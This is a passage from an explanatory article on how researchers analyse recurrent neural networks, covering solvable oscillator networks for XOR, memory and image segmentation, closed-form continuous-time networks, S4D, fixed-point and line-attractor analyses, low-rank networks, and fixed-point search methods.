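The same calculation works for the two-unit linear network whose modes, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have eigenvalues 1 and 0.4. Suppose the network should reach (1, 0) after two steps. This target equals 0.5 (1, 1) + 0.5 (1, −1). Dividing each part by the square of its eigenvalue gives the starting state, 0.5 (1, 1) + 3.125 (1, −1), or (3.625, −2.625). From there the network goes to (1.75, −0.75) and then to (1, 0).

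Targets further in the future are harder to reach. For a target 50 steps ahead, the two units have to start near plus and minus 4 × 10^19. A computer that stores about 16 digits cannot represent such numbers precisely enough to preserve their average, which has to be 0.5, so it cannot use the inverse formula even though the formula is still exact.

The phase delay determines how soon this happens on the ring. A mode whose eigenvalue in the matrix A is a grows at the rate εa cos φ. Without a delay, cos φ is 1, so the modes grow or shrink at very different rates, and the mode in which all units share one phase soon dominates. At φ = π/2, cos φ is zero and the modes only rotate. At φ = 1.55 radians, just below π/2, the growth rates are about 2 per cent of what they would be without a delay.

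Budzinski and colleagues could produce arbitrary patterns up to ten seconds ahead, but only with φ close to π/2. Outside that range, rounding errors made the inverse unusable. Unless φ is exactly π/2, the amplitudes eventually grow without limit or shrink to zero, so the varied activity is temporary.

Powanwe and colleagues used the solution to work out how long the varied activity lasts, which is roughly the inverse of the gap between the growth rates of the two leading modes. Larger rings settle sooner if the connection strength is fixed, but later if it falls with the square of the number of units. The solution also suggests delaying synchrony by removing the part of the starting state that belongs to the synchronized mode. In a test with 10,000 random starting states, this small change greatly increased the share that still had varied activity much later.

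Powanwe and colleagues describe the activity as consistent with temporary chaos, because nearby states separate quickly in the coordinates they use. But in the original coordinates, the difference between two runs follows the same linear equation as each run, so this kind of chaos is much easier to analyse than chaos in a typical nonlinear network.

### An XOR gate made of phases

Budzinski and colleagues used the inverse formula to build an XOR gate, which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. No single threshold on a weighted sum of the inputs can do this, because if either input alone raises the sum from below the threshold to above it, both together raise the sum even further.

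An invented example with two units shows how phases can solve the problem. The units start at (1, −1). Input X adds (0, 2), and input Y adds (−2, 0). Positive numbers have a phase of 0 degrees, and negative numbers have a phase of 180 degrees. The readout turns on when the two units have the same phase.

| Inputs | State | Phases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | Opposite | 0 |
| X only | (1, 1) | Equal | 1 |
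| Y only | (−1, −1) | Equal | 1 |
| X and Y | (−1, 1) | Opposite | 0 |

If the units influence each other equally, each of the four states is a multiple of one of the modes, (1, 1) or (1, −1). The network then only scales or rotates each state, so the output stays correct.

The gate on the ring works similarly. Either input alone produces a synchronized group in the middle of the ring, but the two together interfere and no group forms. Budzinski and colleagues emphasize that this interference happens in the linear part of the network, but the nonlinear readout is just as necessary. In the toy example, the readout gives the same answer for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and rejects the states in between, which no linear function with a threshold could do.

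### Memory, messages and living neurons

To build a short-term memory, Budzinski and colleagues assigned each of eight items to a position on the ring. An input cued one item, and the network held it for three seconds as a synchronized group at that position. Another input could erase the item or replace it with a different one. In one run, the network switched from item 2 to item 6 after four seconds.

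The network could also carry messages. The position of a synchronized group stood for a letter or a blank space. The sender and receiver shared a secret key, consisting of the frequency ω and the starting state. The sender used the inverse formula to calculate a series of inputs, and the receiver applied them to an identical network, where the letters of "HELLO" appeared one after another. An eavesdropper who knew the connections and the inputs but not the key saw only a synchronized ring.

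This shows precise control over the network, but it is weak evidence that the messages are safe. The attacks in the paper guessed keys at random, whereas a serious attacker would exploit the fact that the equations are linear, which often makes them easy to solve for the unknowns.

In the last test, the researchers replaced the readout with living nerve cells in slices of a mouse's prefrontal cortex. They added up the signals from one group of units, injected the sum into a cell as an electric current, and recorded the cell's response. Signals with the same phase reinforced one another and made the cell fire, while signals with scattered phases mostly cancelled out. Over several trials, the cell fired for the remembered item and not for the others. The readout can evidently be simple and somewhat unreliable. But the one-line formula no longer covers the whole computation, because there is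 no exact formula for when a living cell fires.

In all these tasks, the researchers calculated the behaviour they wanted instead of training the network to produce it. Their work shows how much a network designed from a solution can do, but not that anyone could find such a formula for a network that already performs a task.

### Dividing a picture into objects

In a January 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Liboni and colleagues applied the same approach to image segmentation, the task of grouping the pixels of a picture into objects.

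The network has one complex-valued unit for each pixel, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,024 units. Each pixel sets the frequency of its unit, with brighter pixels giving higher frequencies. The connections between units become weaker with distance, following a bell curve. At each step, the network multiplies its state by the matrix

B = diag(iω) + εA,

where diag(iω) has the pixels' frequencies along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and A contains the connections. The state after k steps is B^k x(0). The starting state is random.

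The method uses two such networks, which the paper calls layers. Layer 1 has long-range connections. After 60 steps, the background units have roughly one phase and the object units another, and a program separates them by comparing each phase with the mean. Layer 2 leaves out the background units, starts again from a random state, and has much shorter connections. Waves of phase then travel across the objects, in a different pattern for each object.

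A program then turns the waves into labels. It calculates how similar the phases of each pair of units were over a period of time and collects the results in a similarity matrix. The three leading eigenvectors of this matrix give each unit a position in three-dimensional space, where units that took part in the same wave lie close together. Finally, the standard K-means algorithm sorts these points into groups. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

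The method correctly grouped an average of 93 per cent of the pixels in 1,000 pictures of two non-overlapping shapes, and 86 per cent in 1,000 pictures of three shapes. Liboni and colleagues describe these results as comparable to earlier work. They also tried five natural images, including a photograph of ten coins and one of a bear, and report that the network separated the objects with the same connection settings.

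The pictures of shapes are a modest test, because the fill tool in a drawing program can separate white shapes on a black background without error when they do not touch. The natural images are harder, but five examples are too few to estimate how often the method succeeds. Overlapping shapes were difficult to separate when they were equally bright, because the phases in the shared area fitted either wave, and easier when their brightness differed.

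### How much of the segmentation is solved

The network's activity is a sum of the modes of B, which explains how one set of connections can produce different waves for different objects. For one picture of a triangle and a square, Liboni and colleagues plotted the phases of the five leading modes. The strongest mode produced a wave across the triangle but gave the whole square nearly the same phase. The next three produced a wave moving clockwise around the square, and the fifth produced a clockwise wave on the triangle. When the triangle was below the square, similar patterns appeared in the new positions.

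This is an improvement over watching the waves in a simulation, but it falls short of the "complete interpretability" that the paper claims. On Budzinski and colleagues' ring, an input changes only the state, so the same modes apply to every input. In the segmentation network, the picture is part of the matrix, so each new picture has its own modes. The paper gives no formula for getting these modes from the pixels, so a computer has to find them numerically. For 1,024 units, this takes on the order of a billion multiplications, while running a layer for 60 steps takes about 63 million. The solution is exact for any number of steps, but it does not predict how the network will treat a picture that nobody has analysed yet, and it is unclear how much a numerical decomposition explains.

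The solution also does not extend to the final answer, because it covers the activity within each layer but not the removal of the background between layers, the comparison of phases or the clustering. K-means requires the number of groups to be set in advance, so the linear network alone does not determine the number of objects. If a pixel gets the wrong label, the modes give the exact state of its unit, but the mistake may have arisen in a later step.

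Liboni and colleagues reply that the network's activity is the key step. The segmentation fails when the connection settings are poor, and they report that the results do not depend on the choice of clustering algorithm. This is good evidence that the waves are necessary, but the formula still does not include the clustering.

The connections did not come from ordinary training either. A formula with only a few adjustable numbers sets all of the roughly one million possible connections in a layer of 1,024 units. Liboni and colleagues tried many combinations of these numbers and kept one that worked. Their 2023 preprint says the search used the training images of a dataset, while the published version specifies two images. Generalizing from very little data is impressive, but the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce modes that are equally easy to read.

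Liboni and colleagues see their network's simplicity as an advantage. Networks with many trained weights can fail on new kinds of picture, whereas theirs worked on thousands of similar pictures after a search on two. Muller told ZME Science that the simplified network was "more flexible than previous approaches". A few modes are enough to approximate the waves, which could reduce computation. Liboni and colleagues also suggest that the network could process another network's output instead of raw pixels, and that ordinary training could adjust the strength and range of its connections.

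Such training would not make the recurrence harder to solve, since the update would still be linear. However, if another network processed the input first, the formula would describe only the computation after that network.

### Trained oscillators and waves

Sindy Löwe and Max Welling, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on a network of oscillators that lacks the exact solution. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2025) replaced ordinary units with oscillators, a design they call AKOrN. Researchers can combine these oscillators with many kinds of connections and train them in the usual way. Each oscillator is an arrow of fixed length that can point in any direction in a space of several dimensions. According to a poster by Miyato and colleagues, the oscillators start in random directions, the network updates them a set number of times, and a readout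 passes the result to the next layer.

Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, summarize evidence that oscillatory neurons do better than ordinary units at discovering objects without labels and at certain reasoning problems. They describe the connections between oscillatory neurons as combining a generalized Kuramoto equation with the standard connections used for ordinary units.

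AKOrN is hard to solve because its arrows are kept at a fixed length. To stay at that length, each oscillator must respond to the others in a way that depends on its own direction, which makes the update nonlinear. Muller's networks avoid this by letting the amplitudes grow or shrink. AKOrN's advantages are that its activity cannot grow without limit and its layers fit into larger trained networks. *Kuramoto Oscillatory Phase Encoding*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, applies similar ideas to vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, by adding a changing phase to each image patch.

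Muller and Budzinski have also worked on trained networks that produce waves. In *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time*, Jacobs, Budzinski and colleagues (2025) asked whether waves could carry information across a picture when each unit is connected only to its close neighbours. They compared the network to a drum, whose size and shape affect its sound because waves travel to the edge and back. If a network behaves the same way, the vibration at a single point can reveal the shape around it.

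They trained a recurrent network to label each pixel as background or as part of a triangle, square, pentagon or hexagon. The readout received the frequencies in each unit's activity over time. The network labelled more than 99 per cent of pixels in new pictures correctly. This figure cannot be compared directly with Liboni and colleagues' 93 per cent, because the trained network learned from labelled examples and had to identify the shapes, while the solvable network only had to separate them.

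The trained network used different frequencies inside and outside each shape, so waves reflected at the boundary. Jacobs and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a common recurrent network with several curved functions in every update, on pictures of Tetris-like blocks. It also produced waves, although nothing in its design favoured them. On pictures containing several handwritten digits, wave networks did better than U-Nets (a standard design for segmentation) of comparable size, despite having fewer parameters.

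These results suggest that waves are a natural way to combine information over a distance, not just a feature that Muller's group built into its solvable networks. The trained networks are still not solvable, since an LSTM applies its curved functions at every step. Jacobs and colleagues instead explain their networks by examining frequencies and comparing readouts. They found, for example, that a readout of the whole history of activity worked much better than one that used only the final state. This is useful evidence about where the information is, though it comes from experiments rather than from solving the equations.

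### Closed forms that make a network faster

Other researchers use closed forms mainly to save computing time. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, introduced networks in which each unit's speed of response changes with its input. A single unit obeys the equation

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA,

where τ and A are adjustable numbers and f is the output of a small nonlinear network.

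If f were constant, the equation would be easy to solve. For instance, with τ = 1, f = 1 and A = 2, a unit that starts at 0 has the value 1 − e^(−2t) at time t. But f changes with the input and the units' values, so the original networks needed a step-by-step numerical solver.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, replaced the solver with a formula. *MTLiquid* (2026), which uses these networks for health monitoring, explains that the formula approximates the solution when the input stays constant for a period and then jumps to a new value. In the practical version, the state at a time t after the last observation is

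x(t) = s g + (1 − s) h, with s = 1/(1 + e^(ft)).

Here f, g and h are the outputs of three small trained networks. At t = 0, s is one half, so the state is the average of g and h. If f is 1, then after three units of time the state is about 95 per cent h. Because the formula contains t, the network can handle measurements that arrive at irregular times.

The preprint *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Models* (2021) reports that its networks train and run between ten and 100,000 times faster than comparable networks that need a solver. On a medical prediction task with data from 8,000 patients, they were 220 times faster, according to MIT EECS's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models*.

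*Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) notes that the approximation gets worse when the nonlinear term is large compared with the linear decay. A review, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), mentions later work with an exact formulation, which a recursive algorithm can calculate to any desired precision. The approximation error may not matter to many users, because they train the networks f, g and h directly on their task and need the resulting network to work well, not to closely match the original equation.

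For the same reason, the formula explains little about a trained network's output. It shows how the state moves between g and h after an observation, but f, g and h are themselves trained nonlinear networks. The formula avoids the small steps between two observations, but the network must still process a long series one observation at a time. Because the state goes back into f, g and h at each new observation, the full expression is as deeply nested as that of any other nonlinear recurrent network.

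### An exact recurrence with a trained readout

Muller's group has since analysed S4D, an existing design for processing sequences, in *An explicit operator explains end-to-end computation in the modern neural networks* (Shikder, Dey and colleagues, 2026). S4D is one of the state space models, and it has a linear recurrence with complex-valued modes that do not interact. In the version they studied, all modes fade by about half a per cent per step but rotate at different frequencies. The activity then passes through GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and a final readout averages the results over time.

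Shikder and colleagues show that the recurrence is mathematically equivalent to a ring of the oscillators described above, and that its modes are waves travelling around the ring. In a test with noisy signals, a single mode was enough to distinguish rhythms of 15 and 20 cycles per second from each other and from pure noise.

The equations of S4D specify how each mode grows and rotates, but they do not arrange the modes in space. Shikder and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the ring as a way of viewing S4D, and it did not come from training. A different arrangement would replace the waves with other patterns without changing any output. The frequencies are part of the network itself, so an explanation in terms of frequencies has a firmer basis than one in terms of travelling waves.

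GELU is the harder part because it mixes the modes. Shikder and colleagues write it as a series that starts with a constant, a multiple of y and a multiple of y², where y is a weighted sum of modes. If y = p + q, then y² = p² + 2pq + q², so the squared term contains products of two modes. The full series is exact but infinite, so for practical use they stop after the squared term and fit the coefficients to the range of values that occurs in the network.

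They tested this on recordings of brain activity, which a trained network sorted into two classes. By the paper's measure, which uses the margin between the two classes' scores, the linear terms accounted for 83 per cent of the network's performance. Adding the squared terms raised this to 94 per cent, so for that network and task, pairs of modes capture most of what the nonlinear function contributes.

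The test conditions favoured the method. The network had a single layer with 64 modes, and Shikder and colleagues fixed the eigenvalues in advance, training only the matrices that mix the modes and produce the output. They also excluded recordings the network misclassified, so the results do not show whether the same few terms would account for its mistakes.

Even the squared terms are too numerous to be a short explanation. If each mode and its mirror image (its complex conjugate) are counted separately, 64 modes give 8,256 possible products of two and 357,760 products of three. To understand an output, someone still has to find the few products that matter, such as the product of modes 4 and 8, which helped to separate the two classes in the paper's example.

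Shikder and colleagues hope that such formulas will let researchers predict a model's outputs without running it, and eventually control language models. Their formula does not yet offer a shortcut, because it adds up a contribution from every time step. Evaluating it requires going through the whole sequence, much as the network does.

Larger models also stack many layers. If a second layer receives squared terms and squares them again, its output contains products of four modes, and a third layer's output contains products of eight. Some newer designs, such as Mamba, change the recurrence with each input. Shikder and colleagues leave this case to future work.

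## Trained recurrent networks simplified to a few equations

Researchers can often approximate a trained recurrent network with simpler equations, even when nobody has found an exact formula for it. They can look for states where the activity barely changes and treat the network as linear near each one. They can also restrict the connections so that one or two variables describe the activity of thousands of units.

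### Linear formulas near fixed points

Suppose we double the weights of the two-unit tanh network, so that the new a is tanh(1.4a + 0.6b) and the new b is tanh(0.6a + 1.4b). A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. This network has three: (0, 0), (0.958, 0.958) and (−0.958, −0.958).

Near (0, 0), the network is again nearly linear. Its modes are still (1, 1) and (1, −1), but their eigenvalues are now 2 and 0.8, so the average of the two units doubles at each step while the difference fades. A fixed point with some growing modes and some fading ones is called a saddle. Near (0.958, 0.958), the tanh curve is much flatter, and the eigenvalues fall to 0.17 and 0.07. Small deviations shrink to almost nothing within a few steps, so this fixed point is stable, as is the one at (−0.958, −0.958).

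The network therefore settles at the positive state if a + b starts above zero and at the negative state if it starts below zero. We still have no formula for the whole path. From (0.1, 0), the linear formula around zero predicts (0.426, 0.374) after three steps, and the network is at (0.394, 0.352). After five steps the formula predicts (1.62, 1.58), which is impossible because tanh outputs stay below 1, and the network is at (0.855, 0.851). By then the linear formula around (0.958, 0.958) is more accurate.

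In a large network, nobody can find the fixed points by inspection. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a way to search for them. A program runs the trained network on its task and records the states it passes through. Starting from many of these states, it then looks for nearby minima of

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²,

where F(x) is the rate at which the state x changes. This quantity is zero only at a fixed point. Running the network forwards would find only stable fixed points, and running it backwards would find only those that are unstable in every direction. Minimizing q finds saddles as well.

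At each point, the program calculates the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a small change in any unit affects the rate of change of every unit. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the local modes. These networks run in continuous time, so a mode fades if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if it is positive.

Sussillo and Barak tried this on a network of 1,000 units trained to remember three bits. Each of its three inputs is usually zero but sometimes sends a pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output has to hold the sign of that input's latest pulse and ignore the other two, so the network must be able to store eight different combinations of signs.

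The search found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles between neighbouring memories, each with one growing mode. The other two each had four growing modes and no obvious function.

To check what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse that should flip one bit. After a weak pulse, the network returned to its old memory. Stronger pulses brought it closer to a saddle, until one was strong enough to move it across to the new memory. The saddle therefore acts as a threshold between the two memories. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them, which a hand-designed network would not need.

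### Slow points and constant inputs

A network can also store information without a true fixed point, as long as its activity drifts slowly enough for the task. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. They found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points on it. The drift was visible in runs of 1,000 seconds, but a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds.

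Inputs can create or remove fixed points. Another of their networks, with 200 units, received a constant input specifying which of 51 frequencies to produce. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two growing, rotating modes. The modes' rotation speed closely matched the required frequency, even though the activity never came near the fixed point. They confirmed that the linear term was at least twice the size of the next term, so the linear approximation worked far from the fixed point in this case, but the range over which it works has to be measured for each network.

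### Choosing which evidence counts

A well-known use of the method comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). The researchers trained two macaques to watch moving coloured dots and report either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers collected almost 287,000 trials and analysed 388 single-neuron recordings and 1,014 recordings of small groups of neurons.

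Irrelevant motion evidence still appeared strongly in recordings from the brain area that makes the choice, contrary to a common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches that area. To find out how a circuit could receive evidence without using it, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task, specifying the correct answers but not how to reach them. The network's inputs were noisy motion evidence, noisy colour evidence and the cue.

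The trained network had a line of near-fixed points, called a line attractor, for each cue. Each line ended in two stable states that represented the two choices. The network's activity can stay almost anywhere along the line, but quickly returns to the line if pushed off it. Relevant evidence moves the activity along the line, so its position records the total evidence so far.

A brief pulse of motion evidence initially moved the state along the line by a similar amount under both cues. The movement lasted under the motion cue, but the network undid it under the colour cue. A toy version with two variables shows how this can happen. Let p be the position on the line and q the activity in a direction that fades in one step. Motion evidence adds 1 to both. Colour evidence adds 1 to p and subtracts 1 from q.

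| Cue | Next p | Next q | Lasting effect of motion | Lasting effect of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | p + q | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour | p − q | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The two kinds of evidence have the same immediate effect on p, but only one has a lasting effect. Mante and colleagues call the combination that lasts, here p + q or p − q, the selection vector. The weights are the same under both cues, but each cue moves the network to a different region of its state space, where the local linear system is different. The linear systems closely reproduced the full network's responses to short pulses.

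This is good evidence about the artificial network, but weaker evidence about the monkeys. The monkeys' signals for momentary evidence faded before the end of the viewing period, but the network's did not. One monkey's colour signals also did not rule out the older filtering theory. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) later fitted linear models to the monkeys' recordings. A model in which the cue changes the effect of the recurrent connections fitted as well as one in which it changes the inputs. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* describes early filtering as still under debate. In an artificial network, researchers can settle such questions by inspecting the weights.

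### Adding up positive and negative words

Line attractors also appear in networks that process text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used three datasets, the largest with 500,000 Yelp reviews. For each kind of network, they found about 500 near-fixed points.

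In nearly all cases these points lay along a line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other, and neutral words had little effect. In the linear approximation, the eigenvalue of each mode determines how quickly a word's effect along that mode fades. Along the line, the eigenvalue is almost 1, so the effect persists and it hardly matters how early a word appears. The final score is then approximately a sum of one number per word, where each number is that word's contribution.

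In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode would retain about 84 per cent of the effect of the first word, and the other two about 17 per cent each.

A sum like this ignores word order, so it counts "not" and "bad" separately in "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their account incomplete. A simple classifier that ignores word order got 93.4 per cent of Yelp reviews right, compared with 95.1 per cent for the LSTM. On film reviews from IMDB, the simple classifier did better than all four networks. Adding up words may therefore account for most of what these networks do, but probably not for their advantage on Yelp.

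*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) addressed the missing part with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the meaning of the next four. The trained networks again had a line attractor. They also had other modes around it that faded quickly, consistent with the short effects of these two words.

For N classes, the near-fixed points form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, according to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026). This shape is a line for two classes and a triangle for three. In the triangle, the state moves towards the corner for the class with the most evidence.

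### How the errors build up

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also measured how well the linear systems predict the LSTM's next state. They used the linear system of the nearest fixed point at each step, and the error was around 10 per cent of the size of the state. Over many steps the errors accumulated and the predicted path moved away from the real one. The linearized network was much worse than the LSTM at classifying whole reviews.

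The task does not seem to require nonlinear functions, because a linear model trained directly was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM. The problem lies in the approximation. A line attractor probably makes the problem worse, since the slow mode that preserves a word's effect for hundreds of steps also preserves any error along the line. The line attractor therefore describes well how the network accumulates evidence, but it cannot replace the network.

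Sussillo and Barak had a similar problem with their moving-average network. They replaced it with a set of linear systems, one for each of 2,000 slow points, and at each moment used the system for the nearest point. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to store it and move the previous pulse into second place. The linear systems' mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the old one. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses between about −1 and 1.

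In 2021, Jimmy Smith, Scott Linderman and David Sussillo proposed training the approximation together with the network. A second, smaller network receives the current state and chooses the point around which to linearize. Training favors points that are fixed points of the main network and linear systems that, chained together, follow its activity. Researchers don't have to search for fixed points after training or decide which one applies.

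The resulting switching linear model stays much closer to the network over many steps. However, this training also changes the network, because it favours weights for which the linear approximation works. The same objection applies to the constrained picture networks described earlier. The switching also remains nonlinear. Between switches, the model's behaviour is a sum of modes, but the state determines which linear system comes next, so no single formula covers all starting states.

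*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) looks for alternatives to fixed and slow points by fitting simplified models to a network's simulated activity. It notes that a recurrent network is often hard to understand completely even when all its parameters are known.

### One equation for a whole network

In a network with suitable connections, a few variables can describe the activity without any search. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks of N units that obey

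dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j),

where x_i is the total input to unit i and J_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i. In the simplest case, two lists of numbers, m and n, determine all the weights:

J_ij = m_i n_j / N.

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of n, so the matrix has rank one. In a network of 1,000 units, 2,000 numbers therefore determine all one million weights.

If we put these weights into the equation, m_i comes out of the sum:

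dx_i/dt = −x_i + m_i × (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(x_j).

The sum is now the same for every unit. All units receive one common signal, which each multiplies by its own m_i. Any part of the activity that does not follow the pattern m receives no support and fades in proportion to e^(−t). What remains has the form x_i = κ m_i, where κ is a single number that can change over time. Substituting this and dividing by m_i gives

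dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(κ m_j).

This one equation replaces N equations, and it is exact for any activity that follows the pattern m. It is still nonlinear and generally has no closed-form solution, but we can plot its right-hand side to see where κ rises, falls or stays constant.

When κ is small, tanh(κ m_j) is close to κ m_j, and the equation becomes

dκ/dt ≈ (s − 1)κ, where s = (1/N) Σ_j m_j n_j.

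The number s measures the overlap between the two patterns. Small activity fades to zero if s is below 1 and grows if s is above 1. The growth stops because tanh never exceeds 1, so the network settles in a new state. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), the same state with the opposite sign is also stable.

For example, let every m_j be 1 and every n_j be s. The equation is then dκ/dt = −κ + s tanh(κ). With s = 0.5, the only resting state is zero. With s = 1.2, zero is unstable and the stable states are 0.79 and −0.79. With s = 2, the stable states are 1.92 and −1.92.

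These two states can represent a yes and a no. Suppose s is 2, the network rests at −1.92, and a constant input adds c to the right-hand side. The equation gives an exact threshold for c of √2 − ln(1 + √2), or about 0.53. Below this threshold, a resting state with negative κ still exists and the network stays close to it. Above it, that state disappears and κ rises until it is positive. If the input then ends, κ settles at 1.92 and stays there.

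### Designing and training low-rank networks

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this knowledge to choose connections for several tasks. In one, the network should respond to stimulus A but not to stimulus B, each a random pattern of inputs. They set n to the pattern of A and m to the readout weights. Stimulus A overlaps with n, so it produces a common signal that the readout detects. Stimulus B has almost no overlap with n, because two long random patterns rarely resemble each other.

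In another task, the network had to respond only if a noisy input was strong enough on average. Giving m and n an additional overlap made this possible by producing two stable states and a threshold. Bringing the overlap closer to the critical value made the network average the input over a longer time but also lowered the threshold. Researchers can read this trade-off directly from the equations, but would need many simulation runs to find it.

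In a harder task, a cue determined whether the correct responses to A and B were reversed, which is the same logic as an XOR gate. The task required two pairs of patterns, and so a matrix of rank two. Each cue raised the threshold for the response that was wrong in its context.

The three-bit memory network is closely related. Training changed only the weights of its three outputs, which feed back into the network. Sussillo and Barak note that this amounts to adding a matrix of rank three to the original random connections. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic allowed random connections in addition to m and n. Their equation for κ then describes an average over many units, and if the random part is strong enough, the activity becomes chaotic.

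A matrix of rank R gives R variables, but the equations for those variables may still be complicated. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) divides the units into populations with different statistics of m and n. With enough populations, such a network can approximate any system of R variables.

Populations are also useful for switching between tasks. Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues (2022) found in *The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* that tasks with flexible rules required several populations, while various other tasks needed only more variables. The network switches tasks by changing each population's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a small change in input. For tanh units, the gain is the slope of tanh, which is 1 at an input of 0 and 0.07 at an input of 2. A cue that moves one population's input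 from 0 to 2 therefore almost removes its influence without changing any weights.

Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) explain in *The geometry of cognition* that low-rank networks are easier to analyse because the rank limits the number of variables in advance. In other trained networks, researchers have to discover that number from the activity. Some tasks need only a low rank. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, a matrix of rank one was enough. It is less clear how many networks trained without a limit on rank depend on a low-rank part of their connections.

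Each independent pattern of input also adds a dimension to the activity, so a few stimuli add only a few dimensions. *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, 2025) shows that if random input reaches the units in many independent patterns, the activity can become high-dimensional even though the connections have low rank. A plot of one or two variables then leaves out much of the units' activity.

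### Finding every fixed point

A numerical search can miss fixed points, and we can't tell from the results how many it missed. In a recurrent network of ReLUs, we can avoid this problem because the update is exactly linear for each on-off pattern of the units. For each pattern, we solve the linear equations for a fixed point and check whether the solution has the pattern we assumed.

In an example network with units a and b, the new value of a is ReLU(0.5a − b + 1.5) and the new value of b is ReLU(0.5b − a + 1.5), so each unit suppresses the other.

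| Pattern assumed | Solution | Does it fit the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Only a on | (3, 0) | Yes |
| Only b on | (0, 3) | Yes |
| Both off | (0, 0) | No, both units would turn on |

The table proves that the network has exactly three fixed points, whereas a numerical search could miss some. The local eigenvalues show that (3, 0) and (0, 3) are stable and (1, 1) is a saddle, so this is another two-way choice.

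With N units there are 2^N patterns to check. In 2023, Lukas Eisenmann, Zahra Monfared and colleagues published a faster search called SCYFI. It also finds cycles, in which the network repeats a series of states. SCYFI starts by solving the equations for one pattern. If the solution does not fit that pattern, SCYFI next tries the pattern that the solution does fit. In the example, starting with both units off gives (0, 0). Both units would turn on there, so the next round solves the equations with both on and finds (1, 1).

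Every fixed point or cycle SCYFI finds is exact. The search usually needs to visit only a small fraction of the patterns, but it is a heuristic, so in general it cannot guarantee a complete list without checking all of them.

Low rank makes it practical to list every fixed point. In a rank-two network without input, all fixed points lie on a plane. Each ReLU switches on or off along one straight line in that plane, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For 1,000 units, that means checking at most 500,501 regions instead of 2^1,000 on/off patterns. In 2024, Matthijs Pals and colleagues used this to find all the fixed points of low-rank networks that they had fitted to recordings of brain activity. For a fixed rank, the computation grows only as a power of the number of units, but each additional rank multiplies the number of regions, so the method suits networks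 of very low rank.

### When random input drives the activity

Researchers can find every fixed point of a network and still know little about what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent ReLU networks to imitate hidden Markov models. Such a model switches at random between hidden states, and each state has its own probabilities for the visible outputs. Their simplest example has two hidden states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step. One state almost always produces the first of three outputs, and the other the third.

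The main networks had 150 units and received 100 random numbers at each step. Without input, the activity always went to the same fixed point, although the earlier studies might suggest a stable fixed point for each hidden state, as in the three-bit memory. With random input, the activity moved around a closed loop, lingering in one region for each of the two common outputs and passing quickly between the two regions.

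Linearizing around the fixed point does not explain this loop, because in a linear network, random inputs that average zero have effects that average zero. But a ReLU that receives 1 and −1 equally often has an average output of 0.5, so random input can push the activity steadily in one direction. A fixed-point search with the input set to zero will miss this. Torre and colleagues found that the size of the loop grew in proportion to the variance of the input.

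The researchers explained the switching by studying short runs from many places on the loop, together with the local Jacobians and the weights. In the two-state network, a different trio of units starts the transitions in each direction. Larger groups of units accumulate the random input until it turns on one of these trios. Silencing a trio kept the network in its current region, and doubling the trio's activity made the network overshoot the next region. These interventions are strong evidence for the mechanism, but they don't provide a formula for when the next switch will happen.

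Local linear systems were still useful here, both at the network's fixed point and at other points it passes through. The analysis also required knowing the random input, which is part of the mechanism and not just a disturbance.

### Different mechanisms for the same task

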